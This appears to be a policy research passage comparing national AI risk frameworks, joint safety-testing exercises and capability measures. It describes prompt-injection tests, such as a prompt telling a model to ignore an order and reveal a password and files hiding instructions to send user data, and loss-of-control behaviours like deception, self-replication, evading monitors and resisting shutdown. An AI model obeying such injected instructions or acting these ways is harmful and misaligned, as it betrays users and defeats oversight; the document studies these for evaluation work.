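This contrast only partly follows national borders. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) describes the framework of the American company xAI, under which a model should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. That is also a measure of refusals, so an American objection to CAICT's approach would apply to xAI's as well.

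Siddiqui and colleagues found some awareness in China of models that copy themselves or evade human control, but much more discussion of them in the United States. Concern about unusually persuasive AI was also mostly American, although China has long regulated algorithms that can mobilise public opinion. Both governments wanted standardised evaluations, but they agreed less on what the tests should look for. Biden's order called for tests that were "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized", and China's standards agency called for standard evaluation methods.

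### Chinese and European lists since 2024

The lists have since moved closer together on the most serious risks. TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, has revised its AI Safety Governance Framework every year, and published the second edition in September 2025. Sheehan and Singer (2025) found in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that this edition showed growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control, alongside the Communist Party's usual focus on content.

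The current edition, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), keeps three classes of risk: those inherent in the technology, those that arise from its use, and those from its wider effects on society. The English version translates the same Chinese word for the last class as "secondary" in one heading and "derivative" in another. The preface warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, and that people need to watch whether the pace and direction of its development will go beyond what they can predict and control.

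The legal scholar Wen Yuheng described the framework's changes on 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a programme of China's state broadcaster. He said the second edition added effects on employment and ethics, and the third puts more emphasis on AI-controlled machines such as robots and on AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. The framework is non-binding guidance, but Wen expects regulators to judge companies against it.

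China has not replaced its older lists of forbidden content. The Chinese generative AI requirements in the *AIR 2024* study listed 31 risks that companies had to prevent in their models' output, such as promoting ethnic hatred. *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), a later national standard with almost the same title as those requirements, took effect in November 2025.

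The EU's voluntary Code of Practice explains how developers of the most capable general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, has drafted an example of a company framework based on the code. The draft (METR, 2025) covers the code's four main risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. This list is much narrower than the EU's 23 categories in *AIR 2024* and much closer to the lists that AI companies use for their most capable models.

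### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* comes closest to a list written for every country. Its 2026 edition groups its eight risks as follows.

| Group | Risks |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | AI-generated content and crime; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons |
| Malfunctions | Unreliable systems; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Effects on the labour market; threats to human autonomy |

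All of the Code of Practice's main risks appear here in some form, except radiological and nuclear weapons. Discrimination and privacy, which take up much of *AIR 2024*, have no headings of their own because the 2026 edition concentrates on risks that emerge as AI becomes more capable. A government that relied on that edition alone might therefore overlook harms that its own law already covers.

Bengio and colleagues describe the strength of evidence in words rather than on a fixed scale of confidence. They cite documented cases for some risks, such as fraud with AI-generated voices, but for loss of control they rely mainly on laboratory experiments and on arguments about which experts disagree. Two governments could accept everything in the report and still differ on which risks to test for first.

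More than 100 independent experts contributed to the second International AI Safety Report, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, and the EU, the OECD and the United Nations were among the bodies that nominated its advisers. Nominating an adviser does not commit a government to the report's vocabulary. China nominated one, but TC260 was still using its own three classes of risk seven months after the report appeared. The EU also nominated one, but its AI Act still gives "systemic risk" a different meaning from the report's.

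Researchers and some Chinese developers have taken up more of the vocabulary. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* adopts the report's division of risk management into identification, analysis, mitigation and governance. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), the Chinese AI company Z.AI and the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI cite the report for the standard methods of identifying risks and for the difficulty of making safeguards that survive further training.

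Several of these documents share contributors, however. Stephen Casper, a Harvard researcher, helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, commented on the Z.AI and Concordia framework, and was a lead writer of Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), which sets priorities for safety research. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, the two senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report* from Tsinghua University, sat on the steering committee of the *Singapore Consensus* with Brian Tse of Concordia and several Americans. All the contributors took part as individuals. The similar wording is good evidence that Chinese and Western specialists can agree on a list, but weaker evidence that their governments have independently reached the same view.

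### A Chinese and an American framework side by side

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute, and Concordia AI published the first version of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 and the second in July 2026. Google DeepMind has a comparable document, the Frontier Safety Framework. Flynn, King and Dragan announced its third version in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025).

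| Risk | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Red line | Capability threshold |
| Biological weapons | Red line | Part of one threshold for CBRN weapons |
| Chemical weapons | Separate red line | Part of the CBRN threshold |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No separate red line | Part of the CBRN threshold |
| Manipulation of people | Red line for large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation | Capability threshold, added in September 2025 |
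| AI that automates AI research | Tested in 2025 as "uncontrolled" research | Separate capability thresholds |
| Loss of control | Red line | Plans for models that might resist correction or shutdown |

The two lists have far more in common than the government documents of 2024 did. Other American companies have made similar choices. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 such policies, mostly American and none Chinese, and nearly all published policies have triggers for CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. The obvious gap in the Chinese list is nuclear weapons. This might reflect different priorities, or a belief that an AI model could do little to help someone without nuclear material.

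But the same label can lead to different decisions. Google DeepMind's thresholds describe what a model can do. In the Shanghai framework, as Tse and colleagues explain, a red line is an unacceptable outcome, such as a large biological attack, and "yellow lines" are early warnings that a model is getting closer to it. Judging how close would involve considering the model's abilities, who might misuse it, where people would run it, and how well society could withstand the harm.

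Suppose a model can design the genetic sequence of a dangerous virus. One country requires every company that makes DNA to order to check its customers' sequences, and the other has no such rule. Even if both governments ran the same test and got the same score, the first could reasonably place the model in the green zone, which allows ordinary release, and the second could place it in the yellow zone, which requires restrictions. A rival that heard only "green" could not tell whether the rating reflected the model's limited abilities or the country's checks on DNA orders.

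Tse and colleagues also argue that the danger threshold should be set at a lower level of ability for open-weight models than for closed ones, because developers cannot monitor the users of an open-weight model or withdraw it. Z.AI showed similar caution with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It first let selected security partners test the model, then gave wider access through its own service, and published the parameters only after completing its safety evaluations. A joint threshold for American and Chinese models would have to specify whether it applied equally to open-weight and closed models. Tse and colleagues cite the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, which said in July 2026 that shared, standardised risk thresholds were urgently needed.

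### Loss of control in four documents

China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", as *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) records. The declaration did not call this "loss of control", but four later documents use that term or one very close to it.

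| Document | What loss of control involves | How someone would check for it |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report* (2026) | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it | The report reviews other researchers' tests and sets none of its own |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (2026) | AI improves itself faster than people can foresee or manage | General principles for grading risks |
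| Shanghai AI Laboratory's test report (2025) | Models deceive people, copy themselves, collude or do AI research without supervision | Separate experiments, judged against yellow and red lines |
| xAI's framework (2025) | Measured by how often a model is dishonest | A dishonesty rate below one in two on a benchmark called MASK |

All four are about people losing the ability to direct an AI system, but they differ on what would count as evidence. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a final outcome, which nobody could safely produce in a test. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes Shanghai AI Laboratory's experiments, which looked for behaviour that might lead to that outcome. xAI chose a single measure, MASK, which tests whether a model will contradict what it appears to believe when a user pressures it.

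A model that lied in 40% of MASK's cases would be within xAI's limit, but it might cross one of the Shanghai laboratory's yellow lines if it could also copy itself to another computer. A model that lied in 60% of cases would exceed xAI's limit even if it were too weak to escape.

Specialists are still proposing new definitions of loss of control. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) requires all three of the following conditions: the model has a harmful motive, it is able to cause harm, and it evades monitoring. A model that tried to sabotage its developer in full view of its monitors would therefore not meet this definition, but it would meet the one that the Tsinghua experts proposed in 2025, because it would be failing to operate in line with human objectives. The three-part definition is more useful for designing tests because testers can measure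 each condition separately, but the paper tests it only in simulations.

Governments might find it easier to agree on a test for one specific behaviour, such as self-replication. Siddiqui and colleagues note that Chinese and Western scientists issued a joint statement in Beijing in 2024 that named AI systems copying themselves without permission as a "red line". Shanghai AI Laboratory tests for self-replication. American and Chinese testers could give a model the same computers, tools and time, and record whether a working copy appeared on a second machine. They would not need to agree whether a model that succeeded was already out of control.

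## Do safety institutes that run the same test get comparable results?

Two laboratories testing for the same danger can still report different scores for the same model. Members of the Network studied how this happens in three joint exercises completed between November 2024 and July 2025. No Chinese institute took part, and the testers could discuss their mistakes openly.

### A maths test in three countries

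The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first exercise, a pilot, before the Network's first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024. All three tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) wanted to learn how to run tests jointly rather than discover anything new about the model, and it accepted that at least two of the three benchmarks were probably too easy.

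One of the easy benchmarks was GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. Each institute showed the model eight solved examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same examples. The American team scored 96.4%, but Singapore's first score was 89.9%.

To find out why, the teams exchanged code and logs and read the model's answers together. They found two causes. First, their testing software extracted final answers in different ways. A model may write its answer as "18", "$18" or "18 dollars a day", and the software has to pick out the number. Second, the teams had set different limits on the length of the model's output. A model that reaches the limit while still reasoning never gives an answer, so it gets no mark for that problem. After the teams aligned their settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

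After correction, the share of wrong answers in Singapore's results fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, so about six in ten of the model's apparent mistakes had come from the way Singapore ran the test. The corrected results still did not fully agree. The British score was 94.8%, and its margin of error did not overlap with the American one.

The pilot used two software platforms, Inspect from UK AISI and Moonshot from Singapore. Both send questions to a model, record its answers and calculate scores. The Network did not publish an estimate of how much the choice of platform alone affected results. The causes it identified for differing results were settings, which two testers could choose differently even on the same platform.

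For SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes some unanswerable questions, the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts.

| Institute | Solved examples shown | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | None | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Four | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| United States | None | Yes | Detailed | 82.7 |

The F1 score balances how much of the model's answer is correct against how much of the correct answer it includes. None of the three scores is wrong. The Americans spent extra time improving their prompts, so their score is probably closest to the model's best performance. The British score may be a better guide to what a casual user would get. But if two governments had set a capability threshold at a score of 80, the model would have crossed it only in the American test.

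The American institute also ran a test of general knowledge in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Swahili and Yoruba. But the solved examples were all in English, which may have put the other languages at a disadvantage. Members concluded that they needed native speakers to help design such tests.

The American and British institutes also jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 in December. They aimed to assess new commercial models, not to compare the two institutes' methods.

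### The same model in English and Japanese

The second exercise tested whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea. The United States, which helped lead the pilot, is not listed as a participant in this exercise or the next. Singapore published a report in June 2025, which came out again as a paper in January 2026.

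*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts for the exercise, and the testers used up to 699 in each language. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, other crimes, intellectual property and attempts to get round a model's safeguards. An AI model marked every answer, and then people who knew the language marked them too. The human markers judged an average of 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's to be acceptable.

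Some large differences between languages don't appear in the averages. One part of the test consisted of 251 prompt injections, in which a user tries to make a model disobey its earlier instructions. For example, the prompt might tell the model to keep a password secret, then to ignore that order and reveal the password. Japan's institute reported how often these attacks succeeded.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded in English | Attacks that succeeded in Japanese |
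|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 26.3% (66 attacks) | 63.7% (160 attacks) |
| Model 2 | 23% | 33% |

In English, the two models were about equally resistant to the attacks, but in Japanese, attacks succeeded nearly twice as often on Model 1 as on Model 2. Two governments could therefore use the same 251 attacks, translate them accurately, and disagree about whether one model was much safer than the other.

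Attacks on the model also succeeded more often in Korean than in English. Of the 127 attacks that succeeded in only one of the two languages, 98 succeeded in Korean and 29 in English. On privacy, however, both models tested did worse in English than in their best language, by about 8% for the better model and about 14% for the weaker one.

Translation can also change the question. One English prompt asked a model to "forge" someone's handwriting, but the Malay version used a more innocent word that means "copy". Another prompt asked the model to translate the English word "Hello" into Spanish, but the translator had changed it to the Malay spelling "Helo", and the model refused because "Helo" is not an English word. A tester who saw only the scores might have mistaken this refusal for a safeguard.

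Even a perfectly translated prompt may not have the same correct answer in every country. A Canadian team that tested Cantonese noticed a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The poem's copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so helping the user would not have broken Canadian law. American and Chinese testers would have the same problem with any prompt whose harm depends on national law.

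### People and AI models as graders

The choice of grader can change a model's apparent safety even when its answers stay the same. In the second exercise, the AI grader and the Japanese testers both marked 400 of Model 1's answers to Japanese prompts about crime, privacy and intellectual property. The AI grader found 41 of them unacceptable (about 10%), while the testers found 81 (about 20%). If the limit had been 15%, the model would have passed with the AI grader and failed with the testers.

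The human graders rejected 81 answers as harmful. The AI grader rejected 41 of these and no others, so it missed about half of the harmful answers. Vij and colleagues found that graders most often disagreed about answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful advice. The AI grader often accepted the warning and overlooked the advice.

AI graders can also be biased. In one test, a model wrote a ballad in English and Farsi about a gunslinger who defends his town with illegal ammunition. The AI grader accepted the English version but rejected a similar Farsi version for endorsing illegal weapons. If two countries used a common AI grader, they would need to check it separately in each language.

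Human graders are also inconsistent. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed about the same answers, and some changed their minds when they looked again. In one case, French and English graders disagreed about whether two similar answers on defeating copyright protection were detailed enough to be useful. Still, more than 80% of the differences between results in English and other languages came from differences in the models' answers rather than in how people graded them.

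### Agents that commit fraud or leak secrets

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the largest that the Network's members had run. Singapore led the half on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two agents each tried 156 tasks in English and eight other languages, using simulated tools so they could do no real damage.

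The criteria for passing depended on the task. If a user asked for something harmful, such as another person's chat history, the agent had to refuse. Other tasks were harmless, but a file the agent read contained a hidden instruction, such as an order to send the user's data to a stranger. The agent had to ignore the instruction without refusing the whole task. A third kind of task was vague or risky in a way the user had not noticed. For example, a user might ask the agent to post a set of tweets, one of which contained a password. The agent could pass by leaving out the password or asking what to do.

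According to the human graders, the larger of the two agents passed 46% of its tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. Two AI models also graded the agents. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the human graders in 15% to 36% of cases and the other in 23% to 41%.

These rates are higher than in the second exercise, where the largest disagreement was 18.9%, for Japanese. The difference may be partly because agents' work is harder to mark and because the models and tasks were different. People in the second exercise could also see the AI grader's verdicts while they worked, which may have influenced them. The third exercise kept those verdicts separate.

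Japan's institute published figures showing how much the grader can matter. The table covers verdicts by one of the AI graders on 50 English tasks about leaking information.

| Kind of task | Agent | Passes according to people | Passes according to the AI grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction (25 tasks) | Larger | 21 | 7 |
| Hidden instruction (25 tasks) | Smaller | 1 | 5 |
| Vague or risky request (25 tasks) | Larger | 17 | 17 |
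| Vague or risky request (25 tasks) | Smaller | 7 | 18 |

Across both kinds of task, human graders passed the larger agent on 38 of the 50 tasks and the smaller one on only 8. The AI grader passed the larger agent on 24 and the smaller one on 23. A government that used human graders would conclude that the larger agent was far safer, while one that used this AI grader would see almost no difference. Both sets of grades covered the same runs, so the difference between them cannot come from chance variation in how the agents behaved.

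Agreement was much higher for another combination of AI grader and language. Canada's institute found that one AI grader disagreed with people on only 4% of the hidden-instruction tasks in Farsi. Testers therefore cannot measure an AI grader's accuracy once and apply the figure everywhere.

Human graders could also disagree about the same English runs. On the smaller agent's vague or risky tasks, Japan reported a pass rate of 28% and Australia reported 12%. Australia attributed its low rate mainly to runs in which the agent stopped midway or could not use a tool. The two teams may have classified some of these runs differently, since the rules let graders mark a run "not applicable" if a technical failure made its safety impossible to judge.

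The AI graders could only choose pass or fail. The software limited agents to 25 steps to stop them from getting stuck in loops, and some of the smaller agent's runs ended because it reached that limit. Testers with a higher limit might have seen what the agent would have done next. A common protocol would therefore have to specify the step limit and whether unfinished runs count as failures.

A model can also seem safe because it is less capable. The smaller agent leaked information less often in Farsi than in English. The Canadian testers think this was because it was worse at following hidden instructions in Farsi, not because it was safer. They expect models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language, so a good safety score in a language that a model handles badly may not hold for the next version.

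Mandarin is the language most relevant to China, but Australia provided the graders for it. For malicious requests involving fraud, the larger agent passed 38% of tasks in Mandarin and 56% in English. The AI graders were generally more lenient than people, but in Mandarin both AI graders were stricter than people. If a Chinese institute relied on such a grader in Mandarin and an American one relied on it in English, the same agent would probably look more dangerous in the Chinese results.

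### Settings and faults in hacking tests

UK AISI led the other half of the exercise, on hacking, and ran the tests with Australia and the EU's AI Office. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) describes the Office's part. The testers gave two open models, which the report calls Model E and Model F, 119 puzzles from two benchmarks, Cybench and InterCode. In each puzzle, an agent has to find a hidden string of text by breaking into a system or cracking a code. The agents normally had ten attempts at each puzzle, and the testers changed one setting at a time.

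| Setting | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature (randomness of the output) | From 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E's average InterCode score fell by 39%; Model F's changed little |
| Limit on output | From 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (pieces of text) | Almost no extra successes |
| Attempts at each puzzle | From 5 to 10 | Little further reduction in uncertainty |
| Prompt | Extra instructions on how to reason | Average InterCode scores up to 6 percentage points lower, but no statistically significant effect |
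| Tools | One of the two main tools removed | Slightly lower scores; agents usually found another way |

Temperature made a large difference to only one model. Model F was less affected, probably because the testers had set it to choose only from its most likely next words, which limited the effect of a higher temperature. Two laboratories could therefore report the same temperature and still run a model quite differently if they restrict its word choice differently. In a separate test of fraud and leaks, South Korea's institute varied another model's temperature from 0 to 1 and found no significant effect on its safety.

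The number of attempts matters because the agents were inconsistent. Model F had mixed results on 45 of the 79 InterCode puzzles, solving each one on some attempts and failing it on others. Model E had mixed results on 39. With only one attempt at each puzzle, two laboratories could get noticeably different scores by luck. Averaging ten attempts makes the scores more reliable.

The testers also found faults in the puzzles when they read the transcripts. The instructions for one puzzle were to use a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py". This mistake directly caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. Another puzzle required a file from the internet that the agents could not reach from the test environment, although the testers could open it in an ordinary browser. Both models failed that puzzle every time.

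A keyword search found signs of such environment faults in 13% of Model E's failures and 40% of Model F's. The agents could still have solved these puzzles in other ways, so the faults did not cause every failure, but they may have made both models seem less capable than they were. If several countries had used the same faulty puzzles, their scores could have matched and still been too low. Matching scores are therefore good evidence that laboratories followed the same procedure, but weaker evidence that the procedure measured capability accurately.

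The transcripts also showed that the models failed for different reasons, which the scores alone would not have distinguished. Model F explicitly gave up in about 40% of its failed runs, while Model E rarely did so and often repeated the same reasoning until it ran out of tokens. An evaluator worried about dangerous abilities might encourage Model F to continue, but giving Model E more tokens would probably not help.

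The written report's analysis and charts show that Model E got worse at higher temperatures, but its list of key findings attributes the decline to Model F. Readers can notice the contradiction because Seah and colleagues published the detailed results, which a rival government might not do.

### What the Network's members have agreed

Members met again in San Diego in December 2025, when the Network took its present name. The UK government described this as a renewed focus on the science of evaluation. The joint exercises were already shifting toward that focus, since their organisers cared more about methods than about any model's score.

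After the meeting, members published a list of points on which they agreed. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from February 2026, gives eight principles:

- Decide what a test is for before designing or running it.
- Report the methods in enough detail for others to repeat the test.
- Choose whether to measure a model's best performance or its everyday performance, and set up the test accordingly.
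- Look for faults in both the design and the results, for example by reading transcripts.
- Describe each test separately, including how testers elicited the model's performance.
- Explain the main findings so that non-specialists can understand them.
- Give margins of error and make the test reflect real use.
- Consider different languages and cultures.

Several of these principles address problems that the exercises had exposed. But they are so general that the American and British institutes could have followed all of them and still scored the same model at 82.7 and 73.3 on SQuAD2.0, although readers could then have seen why the scores differed. Members also described the list's scope somewhat differently. The British title refers to "AI evaluations", while NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* describes the list as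 covering only automated evaluations.

The discussions left five questions open:

- Should every test be based on a "risk model", an explanation of how the ability being measured could lead to harm?
- What should testers with little time or money do first?
- What information should they share, and what should they keep secret?
- How flexible should report templates be?
- How should testers evaluate a whole AI system, including its tools and safeguards, instead of the model alone?

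By July 2026, members had published papers on three of these questions, according to UK AISI. France's institute recommended that testers with limited resources first decide which results would change someone's decision, then run quick tests, and run longer ones only if the quick ones find something. Singapore's institute discussed how to build realistic tests of whole systems and how to combine human graders, AI graders and fixed rules. Canada's paper was ISED's advice on sharing information.

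The Network's guidance of July 2026 is more specific than the San Diego principles. NAAIMES distinguishes between how testers obtain a model's answers and how they mark them. Marking should always be comparable, with the same criteria and graders. Prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find each model's best performance, because a prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another. Under this rule, the different SQuAD2.0 prompts could be acceptable, but the different ways of reading GSM8K answers would not be.

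Under the guidance, testers should also check AI graders against human judgements on a representative sample. They should keep full logs and record which company's servers ran the model, since the way one provider runs a model may make it less capable than it is elsewhere. Repeating a test at temperature zero may still produce different answers, because providers process requests in groups, which can slightly affect the output.

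The guidance does not cover tests of agents, although many of its practices apply to them, and members plan to work on agents next. UK AISI's account of the July 2026 meeting in Seoul covers new tools, papers and guidance but does not mention a fourth joint exercise. The United States also seems to be publishing less evidence. Its testing centre had stopped publishing reports by November 2026, according to NetNewsLedger's *White House involvement raises questions about independence of U.S. AI testing* (2026).

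### If the testers were rivals

Only the pilot's report compares several institutes' scores on the same test. In the second exercise, Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, and Japan and Australia repeated some of them. In the hacking tests, the three institutes ran the same baseline before changing different settings, but Seah and colleagues reported the effects of the settings, not the differences between institutes. The best evidence that institutes can get comparable results therefore comes from an easy maths test, where they got them only after comparing their code. We still don't know whether they could get comparable results when testing agents or dangerous abilities.

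American and Chinese testers could repeat the pilot without much risk, since it used an open-weight model and public benchmarks. If their scores differed, they could exchange logs and look for the cause. The main difficulty might be deciding whether to trust a correction. Singapore's score changed after its team compared results with the others, who had seen the code and knew why. A suspicious government might instead think its rival had adjusted the software until it produced a convenient score.

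After the pilot, members discussed registering experiments in advance, which would reduce this problem. Each government could record its settings before the test and its first score before seeing the other's. Both could then publish every later correction and the reason for it. A six-point gap would still cause some suspicion, but each side could check whether the explanation accounted for it.

The two sides would also need to test their graders. American and Chinese specialists could mark the same sample of answers, in both languages, without seeing each other's marks or an AI grader's. This would show how often they disagreed before anyone used the marks to judge a model. Some disagreements would probably remain, especially over political content, and the governments could leave those questions out of the common score.

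Tests of weapons knowledge would be harder to debug together, because full logs could contain dangerous information or show how to defeat a model's safeguards. The two governments could first align their software on harmless tasks and then run the secret tests separately. They would have to assume that the software worked equally well on both, but some errors affect only particular tasks, as with the faulty InterCode puzzles.

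## Can results from different tests be placed on one scale of capability?

The American and Singaporean scores on GSM8K converged because both teams ran the same test. The United States and China are more likely to run different tests and keep the most sensitive questions secret, so they would need a common scale of capability to compare results. Officials could describe the same model in any of these ways (the figures are invented).

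| Scale | Description of the model | What the scale measures |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5 × 10^25 operations | The arithmetic that went into training it |
| Time horizon | 8 hours | The length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time |
| Combined index | 1.5 units above an older model | Its overall performance on many benchmarks |
| Level in words | "High" for biological weapons | Whether it fits a written description of an ability |

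### Counting the arithmetic

The unit of training compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Engineers often estimate the total for a language model as six times its number of parameters times the number of tokens in its training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text would need about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

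That total exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^25 but not the 10^26 threshold in two American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

Compute is an attractive common unit because a developer can calculate it without any test questions, prompts or graders. But developers keep learning to build more capable models with less compute. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. They included some of the most capable models of their time. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, and a colleague, Sam McCandlish, published the same fact that day. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish warned that a threshold of 10^26 could miss capable models, and said Anthropic had recommended 10^25 since June.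 The lower threshold would probably bring more of Anthropic's own models under regulation, which makes the advice more credible.

The word "most" allows exceptions. In a LessWrong discussion of the disclosure (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026), backslashN noted that the totals include the later stages of training, but another user replied that Anthropic's largest models could still have exceeded 10^26.

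A lower threshold would also go out of date. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a level that takes 10^26 operations to reach today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year, and would fall below the EU's threshold after about 15 months. The estimate is very uncertain, because the three families of models behind it gave results ranging from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement. Two governments that wanted a compute threshold to keep tracking the same ability would have to lower it often, and they might disagree about how fast.

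More training does not guarantee a better model either. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet assessments did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Compute can help governments decide which models to test first, but it is a poor substitute for testing them.

### Measuring a model before its training is finished

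In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another common measure, pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. If it gives the correct next token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln(p). A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 25% gives 1.39, so a lower loss means better predictions. Pachocki suggested that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and pause at each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

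Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures in reply, but the two companies' figures don't show whose models are ahead. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Governments could reduce this problem by measuring every model on the same unpublished texts, though they would have to agree on how much of the text should be in Chinese.

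They would still not reflect what a model learns after pretraining. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to teach it to write code, solve problems and behave as an assistant. This stage can greatly increase a model's abilities without changing its pretraining loss, as Kaplan showed with figures for OpenAI's models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
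|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. The relationship between loss and ability also seems to change over time. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of the debate by the Chinese technology site 机器之心, cites an analysis by METR. The analysis found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about four to ten times faster since early 2026, while scores on a general index had not accelerated nearly as much. A sudden fall in loss may be a useful early warning, but a rival cannot infer from it what the finished model will be able to do.

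### How long a task can the model finish?

METR's time horizon measures finished models in units of time, which officials can understand without any knowledge of AI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in human expert time, that an AI agent is expected to complete with a given reliability. Testers usually quote the horizon for 50% reliability.

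To calculate a model's time horizon, METR times people on a set of tasks and has the model attempt each task about eight times. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR then fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the time people took. If the curve gives a 73% chance on four-hour tasks, 50% on eight-hour tasks and 27% on sixteen-hour tasks, the model's 50% horizon is eight hours, but its 80% horizon is only about three hours. Two governments would therefore need to say which success rate they meant.

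*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, with OpenAI's o3 reaching about 110 minutes. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were still improving rapidly but were becoming harder to measure.

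METR built its horizon measure mainly from software and research tasks, so a long horizon doesn't mean that a model can do any job of that length. According to METR's list of limitations (2026), horizons for mathematics are fairly similar, but those for visual computer use, such as clicking through menus, are 40 to 100 times shorter. A model with an eight-hour software horizon might have a horizon of 5 to 12 minutes for visual work. The November update also included tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

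A model's time horizon also depends on which people the testers time. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If Chinese testers timed faster workers than American testers did, the same model would get a shorter horizon in China, which could be about three and a half hours instead of eight. The two countries could avoid this by using one set of human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so they could compare rates of progress more safely than individual horizons.

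Long tasks are also scarce, because paying experts to spend days on a test is expensive. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that METR's data had only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range, where the leading models of 2025 scored. The tasks' topics were public, so a developer could improve its model's result by training on similar work, perhaps without meaning to.

Equal proportional increases in time horizon do not represent equal increases in ability either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that took people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, so a model could go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon with little improvement. Going from 30 minutes to five hours was much harder, although both are tenfold increases. A government that tracked only the horizon could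 be alarmed by the first increase and underestimate the second.

### Linking two tests through a shared model

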